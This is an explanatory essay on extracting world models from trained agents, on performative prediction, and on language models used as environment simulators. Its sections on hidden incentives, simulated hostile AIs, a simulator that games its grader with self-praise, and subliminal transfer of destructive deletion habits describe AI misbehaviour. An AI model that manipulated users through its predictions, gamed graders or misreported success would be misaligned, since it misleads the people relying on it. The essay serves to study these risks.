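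When outcomes are random, the general guarantee requires as many goals as there are states. Fewer are usually enough if each action has only a few possible results. If an action has N possible next states, all known beforehand, N − 1 goals are typically enough, which is why two goals were enough for three cells. Using several policies or discount factors with one goal doesn't always work in place of using more goals. Letcher and colleagues describe environments with four or more states where no single reward function identifies the kernel, however many policies and discount factors the extractor has values for.

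### From FourRooms to a robot arm

Letcher and colleagues trained model-free agents in FourRooms, a grid of 68 open cells in four connected rooms. They extracted a world model from each agent's Q-values, planned new routes in it, and compared the results with the best possible ones. The new tasks included cells that the agent had to avoid.

| Version of FourRooms | Effect of an action | Training goals | Result on the new tasks |
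|---|---|---|---|
| Deterministic | Moves the agent as chosen | 1 | Optimal |
| Windy | Goes the chosen way half the time, otherwise to one side | 4 | Within about 1% of optimal |
| Teleporting | Moves the agent as chosen, but four cells send it to a random place in the opposite room | 20 | Within about 0.1% of optimal |

The setup made extraction easier in the first two results. In the deterministic version, the single goal included a random penalty for each cell, so that no two cells would be worth the same. In the windy version, Letcher and colleagues gave the extraction procedure the constraint that the agent could only stay put or move to a neighbouring cell. The teleporting result is the most impressive, because the general theorem guarantees success only with 68 goals.

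An earlier poster on the method, *Extracting World Models From Q-values*, shows the effect of using too few goals. In another 68-state version of four rooms, the model extracted from 40 goals matched the environment perfectly, and its plans avoided a forbidden cell. With 35 goals the plans were inefficient, and with 30 they were dangerous. A model that lacks some of the transitions can still produce plans with no sign of a problem, so an engineer who stopped at 30 goals might not notice the error until the agent followed a bad plan.

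Reacher is a simulated arm with two joints. Letcher and colleagues trained an agent to move the arm's fingertip to four positions, then extracted a model of the joint angles and speeds. The agent's Q-values were rather inaccurate, with a normalised error of 0.57, but the model's error was only 0.00012. One likely reason is that P-learning compares the agent's values with one another. If the values of a state and its successor are both too high by 0.1, the comparison is off by only 0.001 with the discount factor of 0.99 used here.

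Letcher and colleagues then trained policies entirely inside the extracted model. These policies did nearly as well as the best possible ones at reaching a more distant position, a particular pair of joint angles and a particular speed of rotation. The original agent had never received a reward for speed, but it had to take speed into account to predict when the fingertip would arrive, and P-learning recovered that knowledge.

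They also compared 42 network sizes. The better an agent did at its own goals, the smaller the error in its extracted model (a rank correlation of −0.98). This supports Richens and colleagues' claim that more capable agents hold more accurate models, at least for agents that share a task and a training method.

#### Two agents with different goals

The MountainCar experiment most directly tests whether an agent's goals carry over into the world model extracted from it. In MountainCar, a car too weak to drive straight up a hill has to rock back and forth to build up speed. Letcher and colleagues trained one agent to reach four positions and another to reach four velocities, then extracted a world model from each. The two models were nearly identical, with a normalised difference of 0.00017. Their error against the real dynamics was about 0.007, or 42 times as large.

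The difference in goals barely affected the models. The test resembles the missing experiment on world models trained under different rewards, but Letcher and colleagues compared the models directly instead of training new agents in both. It covers one simple environment, in which predicting either goal required both position and velocity. P-learning would get no information about a feature that the agent's goal didn't depend on, such as a bystander who never gets in the way.

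The models extracted from the two agents mostly shared their errors, perhaps because the agents had the same network design and training method. The agreement between the models therefore made both look far more accurate than they were, which could mislead an engineer who compared extracted models to check their accuracy.

### When nobody knows the agent's goals

Richens and colleagues choose the agent's goals, and Letcher and colleagues know the rewards used to train it. This information is missing for a person, or for an AI that may have picked up goals its developers never intended.

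Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, study the opposite problem. They assume that an observer knows the environment and can perfectly predict what a person will do in every situation. The observer wants to split this behaviour into a reward, which represents what the person wants, and a planner, which is whatever turns those wants into actions, including the person's mistakes and biases.

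Behaviour alone doesn't determine the split. For any behaviour and any reward, some planner connects the two. Suppose a robot always drives to the packing station. At least three explanations fit:

- It wants nothing, and its planner drives to the station regardless of the reward.
- It gets a reward for each action it in fact takes, and its planner picks the action with the highest immediate reward.
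- It gets a penalty for each action it in fact takes, and its planner picks the action with the lowest immediate reward.

Preferring simpler explanations does little to rule out these absurd-looking ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward. Any correct pair can generate the behaviour, so its program can't be much shorter than the shortest program for the behaviour. Each absurd explanation needs only that program and a few extra lines, so it is almost as short as any explanation can be.

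The true explanation is probably longer, because it has to specify the person's biases, such as how much an irrelevant number affects what they will pay for chocolate, and people disagree about what counts as a bias. Armstrong and Mindermann argue for this step only informally, but they prove that reversing both the planner and the reward gives an explanation of about the same length. So we can't even use simplicity to distinguish what a person wants from its opposite. Taking computing time into account doesn't solve the problem either.

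The proposed remedy is to add assumptions about which rewards are plausible or which behaviour is reasonable. People presumably share many such assumptions, since they often agree about what others want.

#### Why the results are compatible

The proofs start from different information, as the table shows. Inverse reinforcement learning is the usual name for inferring a reward from behaviour.

| Problem | What is known | What is unknown | Can it be found? |
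|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | World model and goal | Policy | Yes |
| Inverse reinforcement learning | Policy, world model, and how rational the agent is | Goal | Partly |
| Richens and colleagues | Choices under many known goals, and how competent the agent is | World model | Yes, within an error limit |
| Letcher and colleagues | Q-values, policy and rewards | World model | Yes, with enough goals |
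| Armstrong and Mindermann | Policy and environment | Goal and planner | No |

Richens and colleagues get a definite answer because they assume the agent is competent at the goals it receives, which rules out Armstrong and Mindermann's absurd explanations. Without that assumption, the world model becomes ambiguous too. Suppose a robot on the slippery floor treats every request for success as a request for failure, and vice versa. In the test with 50 attempts, it would switch bets at k = 5 instead of k = 45. All its choices would match those of a robot that follows its instructions but believes "forward" works only about one time in ten.

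Armstrong and Mindermann give a similar example from poker, in which the same action fits two different combinations of goals and beliefs. Alice holds a strong hand that only one unlikely pair of cards could beat, and Bob has been playing confidently. She calls his bet. She may want money and believe, from the odds, that she has the better hand. Or she may want Bob to win, because she hopes to seduce him, and believe from his confidence that he has the better hand.

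Watching Alice play when she already knows Bob's cards would help, because it would hold her beliefs fixed. Richens and colleagues' method similarly holds the goals fixed. Looking inside Alice's head might also help, but only if the observer already knew what its parts represented.

Extraction works best when the agent's goals are known, but the reason for discarding the agent and keeping its knowledge was that its goals might be unknown. This doesn't always prevent extraction, because Richens and colleagues' condition concerns how well the agent performs, not why it does so. An agent with a secret goal would still give an accurate model if it pursued the goals it received nearly as well as possible. Engineers could check its performance by having it carry out a sample of those goals in the real environment. The remaining risk is that the agent performs well when it has to act but answers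 differently when someone only wants to see its first move.

P-learning doesn't depend on the agent's answers to hypothetical bets, but it needs more information. An engineer who downloaded a checkpoint without a record of its training rewards couldn't calculate M.

### When the agent is wrong about the world

An agent with false beliefs won't be very good at every goal, so the original theorem may not cover it. Richens and colleagues therefore consider a different condition, in which the agent's choices are nearly optimal according to its own world model. The same procedure and error limit then apply, but the procedure recovers the agent's model instead of the real kernel. Asking about deeper goals brings the estimate closer to what the agent believes, even if those beliefs are wrong.

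In their experiment, agents trained on 500 random steps had seen each combination of state and action about five times on average. The error in the models extracted from them fell from 0.171 at depth 10 to 0.155 at depth 200, then stayed there up to depth 600. For agents trained on 10,000 steps, it levelled off at 0.031. Since the extraction method was the same, most of the remaining error must have come from what the agents had learned. Richens and colleagues could measure this error because they had generated the environment themselves. Someone without access to the true kernel would see only that the estimates had stopped changing, and could easily conclude that the extraction had succeeded.

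P-learning also returns a model of the agent's beliefs, but in a looser sense. Letcher and colleagues describe a kernel that satisfies the equation for Q as one possible belief of the agent. If the Q-values contradict one another, no kernel fits them all, and P-learning returns the kernel that fits best overall. The agent may never have acted as if that kernel were true.

Extraction also can't remove biases that came from the first agent's data. A driving agent trained on the logs of the driver who never speeds on ice would believe that speeding causes a crash 1% of the time. Using deep enough goals, an engineer could recover that 1% without also copying the agent's wish to arrive early. But the estimate would still be too low for an agent that always speeds, which would crash 10.8% of the time, because the logs include no speeding on ice.

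## Can a world model learn predictions that steer whoever uses it?

If a bank's customers read a forecast that the bank will fail, they may withdraw their money and make it fail. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey, uses the term performative prediction for cases like this, where making a prediction can change reality. That change can make the prediction come true or turn out false. By contrast, a wrong estimate of the danger of speeding on ice doesn't make the ice more slippery.

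A world model can encode how to manipulate people without having learned to manipulate anyone. In the warehouse, it might correctly predict that workers will clear an aisle if the robot sets off the fire alarm. A new agent rewarded for fast deliveries might find that trick in imagined rollouts, but the incentive to use it would come from the agent's own reward.

A model's predictions can also change behaviour by accident. If a screen shows workers where the model expects congestion, they may take another route and prevent the congestion. The model has learned to steer its users only if training or selection favoured certain predictions because of their effects on people.

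### Byrnes's argument

In 2019, Byrnes argued that a system trained only to predict could start to produce manipulative output in an "interactive environment", where its later inputs depend on its earlier outputs. Unlike a language model that learns from a fixed set of documents, DreamerV3's world model is in an interactive environment, because the actor learns from the model's predictions and then gathers the model's next training data.

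In his main example, engineers ask a system to name a promising material for solar cells, then feed it journal articles about whatever it names. Suppose the articles about pyrite are confusing and those about hematite are clear. A good predictor has to take into account what comes later, since even the choice between "a" and "an" depends on the next word. The system might therefore compare whole continuations, rate the one with the clear articles as more plausible, and answer "hematite". Its answer would then depend on how easy the articles are to predict as well as on how promising the material is.

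One commenter pointed out that this would be a mistake in probability. If the answer "pyrite" guarantees that articles about pyrite will follow, the articles' confusing style isn't evidence against that answer. A system that samples each word from a consistent probability distribution wouldn't make this mistake. Byrnes agreed that it was illogical, but thought a system might still make the mistake if it evaluated a few candidate stories by rules of thumb, as people do. He described the argument as brainstorming and invited readers to test it on language models.

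### What gradient training rewards

The same commenter doubted that gradient descent would teach a system to manipulate. If a model predicts a law about potatoes and the law turns out to be about corn, the update makes "corn" more likely. The update does not reinforce outputs that make the next document easier to predict. Byrnes had also imagined a system that prints a plea for help because someone might respond by feeding it endless zeros, which are easy to predict. The plea would be a bad prediction, so gradient descent would discourage it.

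Byrnes accepted that training wouldn't reward manipulation directly, but he expected manipulation to arise as a side effect of habits that usually improve predictions, such as searching the world model for anything relevant to the next input. The commenter's point about gradients doesn't rule out this side effect, but it removes the most obvious reason to expect manipulation.

A forecast of a bank run shows what gradient training does instead. Suppose customers stay calm if the forecast is below 50%, and a run then happens 5% of the time. If the forecast is 50% or more, most of them rush to withdraw their money, and a run happens 99% of the time. Two forecasts are self-consistent, 5% and 99%. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, call such forecasts fixed points. The expected log loss at a fixed point p is

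L = −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p)

This is about 0.20 at 5% and 0.06 at 99%, so the forecast that causes the run is also the more accurate one.

Gradient training moves the forecast toward the observed frequency of runs, without comparing these two losses. If the initial forecast is 20%, runs happen 5% of the time, and the updates push the forecast down to 5%. If it is 60%, runs happen 99% of the time, and the forecast ends at 99%. Training can therefore produce a model that causes runs, but this depends on its initial forecast, not on how easy runs are to predict.

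If f(p) is the true probability of a run after a forecast of p, the slope of the expected loss is

dL/dp = −(f(p) − p) / (p(1 − p)) − f′(p) ln(p / (1 − p))

Ordinary training follows only the first term, because it treats each recorded outcome as fixed. The second term is the part of the loss that the forecast can reduce by changing the outcome.

Oesterheld and colleagues give a smoother version of the bank run, with fixed points at 10%, 60% and 90%. Ordinary training leads to 10% from any start below 60%, and to 90% from any start above it. The loss is the same at 10% and 90%, about 0.33. But a forecaster that minimised the whole loss would announce about 97%, which would cause a run about 94% of the time. Its loss would be 0.25, even though the forecast is slightly too high.

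"Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules" proves that, under fairly mild assumptions, the best-scoring forecast is almost never a fixed point (a forecast that still matches the forecaster's beliefs once it has been made) unless it lies at an extreme. For a yes-or-no question, a scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small if there is a known limit on how strongly the forecast affects the outcome, but no scoring rule can do this for three or more outcomes.

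### When the protection fails

The protection depends on developers using gradients in the ordinary way. Oesterheld and colleagues list several methods that restore the second term. One is to treat the forecast as an action and its score as a reward, as policy-gradient methods do. Another is to learn a Q-value for every possible forecast and output the forecast with the highest value. A search over training settings can have the same effect if it keeps the settings that give the best total score.

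Selecting among finished models is enough to favor predictions that steer their users. Suppose developers train ten copies of the bank model for ten towns, and five settle on predicting a 5% chance of a run and five on 99%. No update in any copy rewarded causing a run, but if the developers keep the copies with the lowest loss, they keep the five that cause runs.

*Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) points out that a model's predictions can't have influenced data recorded before the model existed. Training on such data therefore neither rewards nor penalises the model for accounting for its own influence, so what it does once people act on its predictions depends on how it generalises. Hubinger and colleagues fear that it might search for a forecast that stays true after people act on it and settle on a very stable one, and very predictable worlds are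 often bad for people.

Users will not reliably ignore a bad forecast either. Someone who reads that a share price will fall is better off selling, even if everyone would be better off if they all ignored the forecast. This reasoning about individual incentives is sound, but the search for stable forecasts is conjecture.

### Experiments on hidden incentives

In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) tested which training methods lead a learner to change its own future data. They built two tasks so simple that a learner would almost certainly act on any incentive that training exposed.

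In one task, the learner predicts two random numbers that each average 0, so the best prediction for both is 0. But if it predicts more than 0.5 for one of them, the other will be exactly 0 on the next step. A prediction just above 0.5 adds about 0.25 to the current squared error but makes the next prediction easier.

The other task is a prisoner's dilemma in which an agent plays against its own previous move. Defecting always earns 0.5 more on the current step, while cooperating adds 1 to the next step's reward. Training counts only the current reward, so the agent should learn to defect. Cooperation is the bad result here because it means the agent is giving up current reward to improve its own future conditions.

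| Training method | Did the learner change its future data for its own benefit? |
|---|---|
| Gradient descent on prediction error | Almost never |
| REINFORCE (a policy-gradient method), current reward only | Almost never |
| Either of these inside population-based training | Often, with large populations |
| REINFORCE inside a second REINFORCE loop | Yes, if the outer loop counted more than one step |
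| Q-learning, current reward only | In three of five runs |

Population-based training runs many learners side by side. At intervals, it replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20% and randomly varies settings such as the learning rate. Krueger and colleagues did not change the loss or the reward, so this outer loop of copying and variation was responsible.

Population-based training produced cooperation even when it selected agents after every step, so looking further ahead isn't the only cause. Krueger and colleagues suggest this happens because an agent that cooperates now probably cooperated on the last step too, and so gets a better reward now.

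The same correlation affects Q-learning. An agent that usually repeats its previous move mostly records a reward of 0 for cooperating after cooperation and −0.5 for defecting after defection, so cooperation looks better than it is. If both previous moves were equally common, cooperating would average −0.5 and defecting 0.

To remove the incentive, Krueger and colleagues moved each learner to a different copy of the environment at every step, so another learner benefited from whatever the first one had changed. This context swapping brought the unwanted behaviour down to nearly the level of ordinary training, although small populations with very frequent selection still cooperated up to 20% of the time. Swapping wouldn't help with the bank forecast, which affects the same outcome that determines its score.

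It also failed in a simulation of news recommendation, where seeing an article made users more interested in its topic and users who disliked the top article visited less often. Population-based training improved accuracy faster than ordinary training, but it changed users' interests more. When the two methods were compared at equal accuracy, it caused extra change only above 60% accuracy, which suggests that only fairly good predictors picked up the incentive.

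These experiments are good evidence that an outer loop can bring out an incentive that ordinary training hides, but weak evidence that a large model would learn how to influence people. The policy in the prisoner's dilemma was a single number, and the recommender was a one-layer network in an environment where any recommendation changed the users.

### Predictions about actions

A forecast that people react to may have no correct value. Suppose regulators rescue a bank whenever the forecast chance of a run reaches 50%. A forecast of 80% then prevents the run, while a forecast of 5% lets it happen, so a model that developers keep retraining will swing between high and low forecasts.

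*Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) shows that a forecast can be correct again if it is conditional on something observable through which the forecast has all of its influence on the outcome. In this case, the forecast affects the chance of a run only through whether the regulators step in, so the chance of a run after a rescue is the same whatever anyone predicted.

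World models already make conditional predictions, because they take the action as an input. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) explains how this creates a new way to steer the user. Suppose a warehouse robot has a 50% chance of delivering a parcel on time by route A and a 25% chance by route B. If the model reports both figures correctly, the planner takes route A, and the model's expected log loss is 0.69. If the model instead reports 20% for route A and still reports 25% for route B, the planner takes route B, and the expected loss is 0.56. The model scores better by sending the robot along the worse route, because the outcome on route B is easier to predict.

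Gradient training doesn't reward the false 20%, but no new data corrects it as long as the planner avoids route A. If an engineer compared several world models by testing each on the data its own agent had gathered, they would tend to prefer the one with the error. Testing them all on the same recordings would remove that advantage.

Hudson proposes using two or more predictors and subtracting the others' average score from each predictor's score. An outcome that is easy to predict then raises every predictor's score equally, so no predictor gains by causing it. Suppose a second model correctly reports 50% for route A, and the planner uses the more favourable prediction for each route. The planner takes route A, and the model that reported 20% scores about 0.22 lower on average than the second model.

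Hudson proves that under this kind of scoring, the planner chooses the best action in every equilibrium. The main results assume that all the predictors have the true probabilities, which world models in practice don't have.

Hudson also tested the idea in a toy environment. Models that trained against each other did not learn to manipulate, even where the environment rewarded it. This training also removed manipulation a model had already learned, faster and more completely than taking away the incentive did.

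### Agents inside the model

Accurate predictions can be dangerous even if training never rewarded the model for their effects. A model that predicts people well has to represent some of what they know and intend.

*Taming Simulators* (Bereska and Gavves, 2023) hypothesizes that a model trained hard enough to predict text will simulate the processes that produced it. These can include agents whose goals have nothing to do with prediction. For example, a model continuing an adventure story has to produce villains who work against the hero.

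Bereska and Gavves worry that simulated agents could "break out". Their example is a chatbot that convinced its operator that it was sentient and asked for help. This shows that a simulated character's words can influence a reader, but not that the character had a plan for the world outside the simulation.

Some simulated people might also suspect that they are in a simulation. Hubinger and colleagues imagine a company that bases its decisions on a simulated interview with Bill Gates. The simulated Gates might work out from the questions that someone is using his answers to run a company, and nobody knows how he would react. The model might keep simulated people from noticing such clues, but that could make its predictions less accurate. Hubinger and colleagues consider this problem minor because users can ask about situations that would be plausible in real life.

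They are much more worried about predictions of what a hostile AI would write. Suppose a user asks the model to continue a document, dated next year, that solves the problem of making advanced AI safe. The model might assign a probability of 1 in 10,000 that people will write such a document by then, and 1 in 1,000 that a deceptive AI already exists and would publish a fake solution. If these are the only two explanations, the document is ten times as likely to be fake as real. The model would then produce its best guess at a text designed to manipulate the reader.

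The same calculation limits how much users can safely ask for. If they ask for something less likely than the hostile AI itself, the model will mostly return that AI's work. Hubinger and colleagues suggest asking about worlds where powerful AI is unlikely, such as one where a disaster has destroyed the chip factories. But no such condition can reduce the risk below the probability the model assigns to a hostile AI already existing. These probabilities follow from the assumptions, but it is unknown what probabilities a real model would assign to such explanations.

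A commenter on *Research Agenda* raised a similar objection to Ruthenis's plan for a standalone world model. The commenter argued that agents shape so much of the world that a good model has to include them. Some of those agents will act on the possibility that they are simulated, and in an accurate simulation some of them should.

Ruthenis agreed that this was one of the main failures his project had to prevent, and had therefore suggested leaving agents out of the data. A model of biology might be enough to design treatments that enhance human intelligence. The commenter replied that agents also emerge in biology and that people choose which observations to record, so removing every trace of them could make the model extremely unreliable.

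Ruthenis also argued that an agent escaping from a simulation is a modelling error, and that a process powerful enough to build the model should be able to correct the error. The commenter disagreed, arguing that some real people already behave as if they were in a simulation, so a model that predicts this behaviour is working correctly.

Ruthenis's better answer is that his model would work with abstractions instead of simulating people in detail, much as a mathematician can write sin(x) without adding up the infinite series. He also proposed restricting what can leave the simulation. An agent that can output only a computer-checked proof can do useful work but can't send messages. Both approaches reduce the risk for narrow technical questions, but they help less when the user wants to know what people will do, because a prediction that leaves out their reasoning may be wrong.

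The worry applies only to a model that represents people in enough detail to include their suspicions. A model that predicts only whether a bystander will step aside does not represent suspicions. For large models, it remains conjecture that a simulated agent would try to influence the real world through the model's output.

### Would the effect move to a new agent?

A new agent that reuses the encoder and dynamics would also get any information they contain about how people react. Whether it used that information would depend on its reward and planner.

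A self-fulfilling forecast needs people to act on it. Suppose engineers take the bank model that settled on a 99% forecast to a town where nobody reads forecasts. Runs happen there 5% of the time, so the model's expected loss jumps from 0.06 to about 4.4, and further training would soon correct the forecast. In a town where customers read and believe the forecast, the model would cause runs again and look accurate.

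Good results with the first agent's users can therefore be misleading. *Performative Learning Theory* (Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues, 2026) examines how well a model's accuracy carries over from a sample to a wider population when both react to its predictions. In the worst case, the sample's reactions make the predictions come true, but the population's reactions make them false.

The understated estimate for route A would probably last longer. A new agent's planner would avoid the route for the same reason the old agent's planner did, so even if the new agent kept training the model, it might never collect the data needed to correct the estimate. Making the robot try route A occasionally would expose the error.

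It is harder to say what would happen to a general habit of choosing predictions for their effects. If the habit were in the model's weights, it could adapt to the new agent's users, unlike a fixed forecast. The learners that Krueger and colleagues studied were too simple to have such a habit. Hudson found that removing the incentive undid learned manipulation less completely than competitive training did, which suggests that moving a model away from the setting where it learned to manipulate may not be enough to undo the habit.

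## What if the world model is itself a trained agent, such as a language model?

A language model used as a world model has usually been trained as an agent already. Its developers trained it on text that people wrote, then trained it to answer questions and carry out tasks, and only later used it to predict what a website would show next. The first agent and the world model are then the same network, so any habits or values it acquired in training are in the same weights as its knowledge of websites.

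### Playing a website, a terminal or a user

*Qwen-AgentWorld* (Alibaba's Qwen Team, 2026) describes a language model that simulates seven kinds of digital environment, including terminals, search engines and Android phones. To simulate a terminal, the model gets a prompt that tells it to act as one, lists what the agent can type, and describes the starting state, such as the installed software and the free disk space. The prompt can also add conditions, for example that the disk should fill up halfway through an installation. When the agent types a command, the model writes what the terminal would print, without running the command on a real computer. The agent then reads that text and types its next command.

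A web page or phone screen works the same way, with a text description of the buttons and menus instead of a picture.

A good prediction can take several steps of reasoning. In one of the Qwen Team's examples, a command fetches data from a local server and passes it to a formatting program. The model inferred that the server software was missing, so the server had never started. It then predicted that the fetch would return nothing and that the formatting program would therefore fail with a particular error message.

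A language model can simulate a user by taking a description of a person and writing that person's replies. *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) points to a growing body of work that uses simulated users to optimise language models. Errors are harder to spot in these replies than in a model's prediction of what a command will output. Anyone can check that prediction by running the command, but there is no single correct reply from an annoyed customer.

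Developers use simulated environments because real ones can be slow, expensive or dangerous. *World Models as an Intermediary between Agents and the Real World* (Yang, 2026) gives the example of an agent that learns by trial and error in a live user account, where it could move money or do something irreversible. *Simulating Environments with Reasoning Models for Agent Training* (2025) shows that a language model can write realistic feedback without any data from the real test environment, given the tool specifications, a sample interaction and the response formats.

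Feedback that looks realistic may still be wrong. *EnvSimBench* (2026) attributes such errors to a basic mismatch between language models, which generate likely text, and software, which follows exact rules. On the Qwen Team's own benchmark, the best simulator scored 58.7 out of 100 overall, and no model scored above 38 at simulating a search engine.

### One training step in DreamGym

In *Scaling Agent Learning via Experience Synthesis*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2025) describe DreamGym, a system from Meta that trains agents in a simulated world. To make the simulator, they took recordings of agents using real environments and had a language model explain why each action led to the next state. They then fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, one of Meta's open models, to write both the explanation and the next state.

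A training step then goes as follows:

1. The agent gets a task, such as buying a certain pair of shoes, and a text description of a page. It chooses an action, such as clicking on the second result.
2. DreamGym finds similar past interactions in a store of examples. It gives these to the simulator along with the task and everything that has happened so far.
3. The simulator reasons about the action, then writes the next page and a reward. The reward is 1 if the agent has just completed the task and 0 otherwise.
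4. Once the agent has made several attempts at the task, a training algorithm compares them. One option, GRPO, subtracts the group's average reward from each attempt's reward and divides by the standard deviation. If two of eight attempts succeed, each success gets a weight of 1.73 and each failure −0.58. The update makes the actions in the successful attempts more likely.
5. The simulator writes new variations of the tasks with the most mixed results. A task's score is the variance of its rewards, which is 0.19 for two successes in eight, 0.25 for four, and 0 if every attempt ends the same way.

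One set of weights therefore predicts what happens, determines what counts as success and selects what the agent practises next. This fits the definition in Yang's paper, where a world model consists of dynamics, rewards and a distribution of tasks. But an engineer who reuses such a model also adopts its criteria for success.

DreamGym's simulator also takes the task as input when it generates the next page. Zhu left the task out of the training triples, assuming that it doesn't affect what happens once the action is fixed. In DreamGym the task can affect the result, so the same click might bring up a suitable pair of shoes for an agent shopping for shoes and a worse selection for an agent shopping for socks. Chen and colleagues include the task because it helps the simulator predict states and rewards more accurately.

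The table shows the success rates of an agent that also started from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and was trained with GRPO. WebShop is a simulated online shop, ALFWorld is a set of household tasks, and WebArena is a set of realistic websites.

| Where the agent trained | Real interactions | WebShop | ALFWorld | WebArena |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real environment | 80,000 | 65.0% | 70.9% | 6.1% |
| DreamGym | 0 | 63.9% | 66.3% | 9.1% |
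| DreamGym, then the real environment | 5,000 | 75.0% | 75.9% | 9.7% |

The zero refers only to the agent's own interactions, since the simulator had learned from real recordings. The paper's text reports success rates above 30% on WebArena, but its results table shows 9% to 15% for agents trained only in DreamGym.

The scores come from the benchmarks, so an agent that had only learned to do well in the simulator would have scored badly. The scores are good evidence that useful skills transfer, but they don't show whether other habits do, because nobody measured those.

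### Habits from the simulator's own training

The Qwen Team trained its simulator in three stages. It first learned from more than 10 million recorded interactions, then from examples of careful reasoning about the next observation, and finally by reinforcement learning. In the last stage, another language model graded each predicted observation on qualities such as format and factual accuracy.

During that stage, the simulator learned to add self-praising phrases, such as "operation completed successfully with all fields correctly populated", because they raised its grade. The team then based a tenth of the reward on checks run by code, required exact matches wherever an output has only one correct value, and hid the simulator's reasoning from the grader. If the simulator kept adding such phrases, an agent practising in the simulated terminal would read that its commands had worked when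 they hadn't.

The simulator also reasoned in ways a physical model wouldn't. When it simulated a search engine, its prompt contained the answer the agent was looking for, and it had to keep that answer out of unrelated results. Some of its reasoning was about what information the agent already had or what the evaluator wanted.

These search experiments give the clearest evidence that a simulator's behavior can change an agent's habits. The team told the simulator to write search results that hinted at the answer without giving it. Agents trained with this simulator went from opening 2.5 full pages per task to 4.0. Agents trained with a real search engine, whose results often contained enough information, dropped to 1.5. The simulator-trained agents also scored higher on a real search benchmark, 50.3 against 45.6.

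Here the team wanted the effect, but an agent would learn unwanted behavior in the same way. It would learn to delete files freely if the simulated computer always reported that deleting them had caused no trouble, and to flatter if the simulated users liked flattery. These lessons would be visible in the transcripts, so a person who read enough of them might notice.

An agent could also learn false facts from a simulated search engine. The team avoided this by setting the search training in fictional worlds, such as one where 430 people have moved to Mars by 2030. The agent then had to learn to search, because its memory of the real world wouldn't help.

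In separate experiments with simulated office tasks, the team wrote a checklist of each task's expected end state and used it to calculate the reward. A checklist is easier to inspect than DreamGym's reward, but it is still applied to an end state that the simulator generated. Training in 4,000 of these environments raised an agent's scores on two benchmarks from 65.4 to 69.7 and from 47.9 to 55.0. The simulator's special training mattered, because the scores were 66.7 and 47.8 when an ordinary Qwen model was the simulator.

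#### No actor to remove

An engineer can reuse DreamerV3's world model without its actor, but a language model has no separate actor to leave out. Telling a language model to behave like a terminal changes its output but removes nothing from its weights.

Another Qwen Team experiment shows how closely prediction and action are connected. The team trained a model, without tools, only to predict single observations, and then tested it as an agent. Its scores rose on all seven benchmarks. For example, it fixed 67.9% of the software problems in SWE-Bench Verified, up from 64.5%. When it wrote down a prediction before acting, the prediction was right 78.3% of the time, up from 69.9%.

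So training on predictions alone changed how the model acted. The experiment didn't test the reverse, but because the same weights produce both a model's predictions and its actions, training it to act in a certain way could well change its predictions too.

### Subliminal learning

Cloud, Le and colleagues reported in *Subliminal Learning* (2025) that one language model can pass a trait to another through text that seems unrelated to it. Nief, Fu and colleagues repeated the experiment in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026). They told a model, the teacher, that it loved a certain animal, then had it continue lists of three-digit numbers. They deleted every answer that contained anything but numbers, and trained a second copy of the same model, the student, on 10,000 of the remaining lists. The student never saw the instruction about the animal. They then asked the student 50 questions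 such as "What is your favorite animal?", 100 times each.

When the animal was the wolf, the share of answers that mentioned wolves rose from 8.9% to as much as 50.4% with Qwen's standard system prompt (the instructions that come before a conversation) in both training and testing. It reached 97.9% when both used a prompt that called the model ChatGPT. But the effect was fragile. Nief and colleagues had trained the student with LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small correction to them. The effect was strongest for medium-sized corrections and vanished when all the weights could change. It also depended on the prompt. A student trained with Qwen's standard system prompt mentioned wolves only 12.9% of the time when tested without it.

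More worrying traits can pass in the same way. In *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026), a teacher with a malicious prompt wrote the numbers, and students trained on them gave misaligned responses 29.55% of the time. A penalty on drift towards the trait during training cut this to 6.45%.

In *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation*, Dang, Xie and Younis (2026) trained a teacher agent to delete files and accounts, then had it write 400 plans for harmless tasks. They discarded every plan that contained a word like "delete" or "purge" and trained a student agent on the rest. When a task could be solved with or without destroying something, the student chose a destructive action first 35.5% of the time, compared with 1.2% for the original model.

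Part of that increase appeared even without a teacher biased toward deletion. Control students, whose teacher had learned from the same tasks with reversible actions, chose destructive actions 6.9% of the time, apparently because the terse format taught them to act immediately. In a simulated environment where agents could investigate first, students of the biased teacher destroyed something in 33.9% of episodes, compared with 11.2% for the control students and 6.4% for the original model.

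The average of 35.5% comes from three training runs with rates of 59.8%, 8.8% and 37.8%, so it is very uncertain. Dang and colleagues couldn't find what carried the trait. The filter removed between 39% and 84% of the biased teacher's plans, so the selection of tasks that remained may have carried the trait, even though each remaining plan was harmless.

#### Why the starting model matters

Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem about a student that starts from the same weights as its teacher. *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026) works through the case of a single training step. In simplified form, suppose that learning the trait changed the teacher's weights by Δ. For some unrelated input, let J be the matrix of slopes that says how much each weight affects the output. The teacher's output then differs from the student's by about JΔ. A gradient step of size η that brings the student's output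 closer to the teacher's changes the student's weights by

ηJᵀJΔ

The overlap between this change and the teacher's own change is

Δ · ηJᵀJΔ = η‖JΔ‖²

A square can't be negative, so the student either moves at least partly in the teacher's direction or doesn't move at all, whatever the input was about.

For example, suppose a network has two weights, and both rose by 1 when the teacher learned to love owls. If the slopes for a number-list output are 1 and 2, the teacher's output is 3 higher than the student's. With η = 0.1, the student's weights rise by 0.3 and 0.6, which moves it towards the teacher and its love of owls. If another student has different starting weights, with slopes of 1 and −2, and the gap in output is still 3, its weights change by 0.3 and −0.6. The overlap with the teacher's change is 0.3 − 0.6 = −0.3, so overall this student moves away from the teacher.

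*Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) points out that the theorem's guarantee covers only the first training step. Real training takes many steps, and the farther the teacher has moved from the starting point it shares with the student, the less of that change the student may recover.

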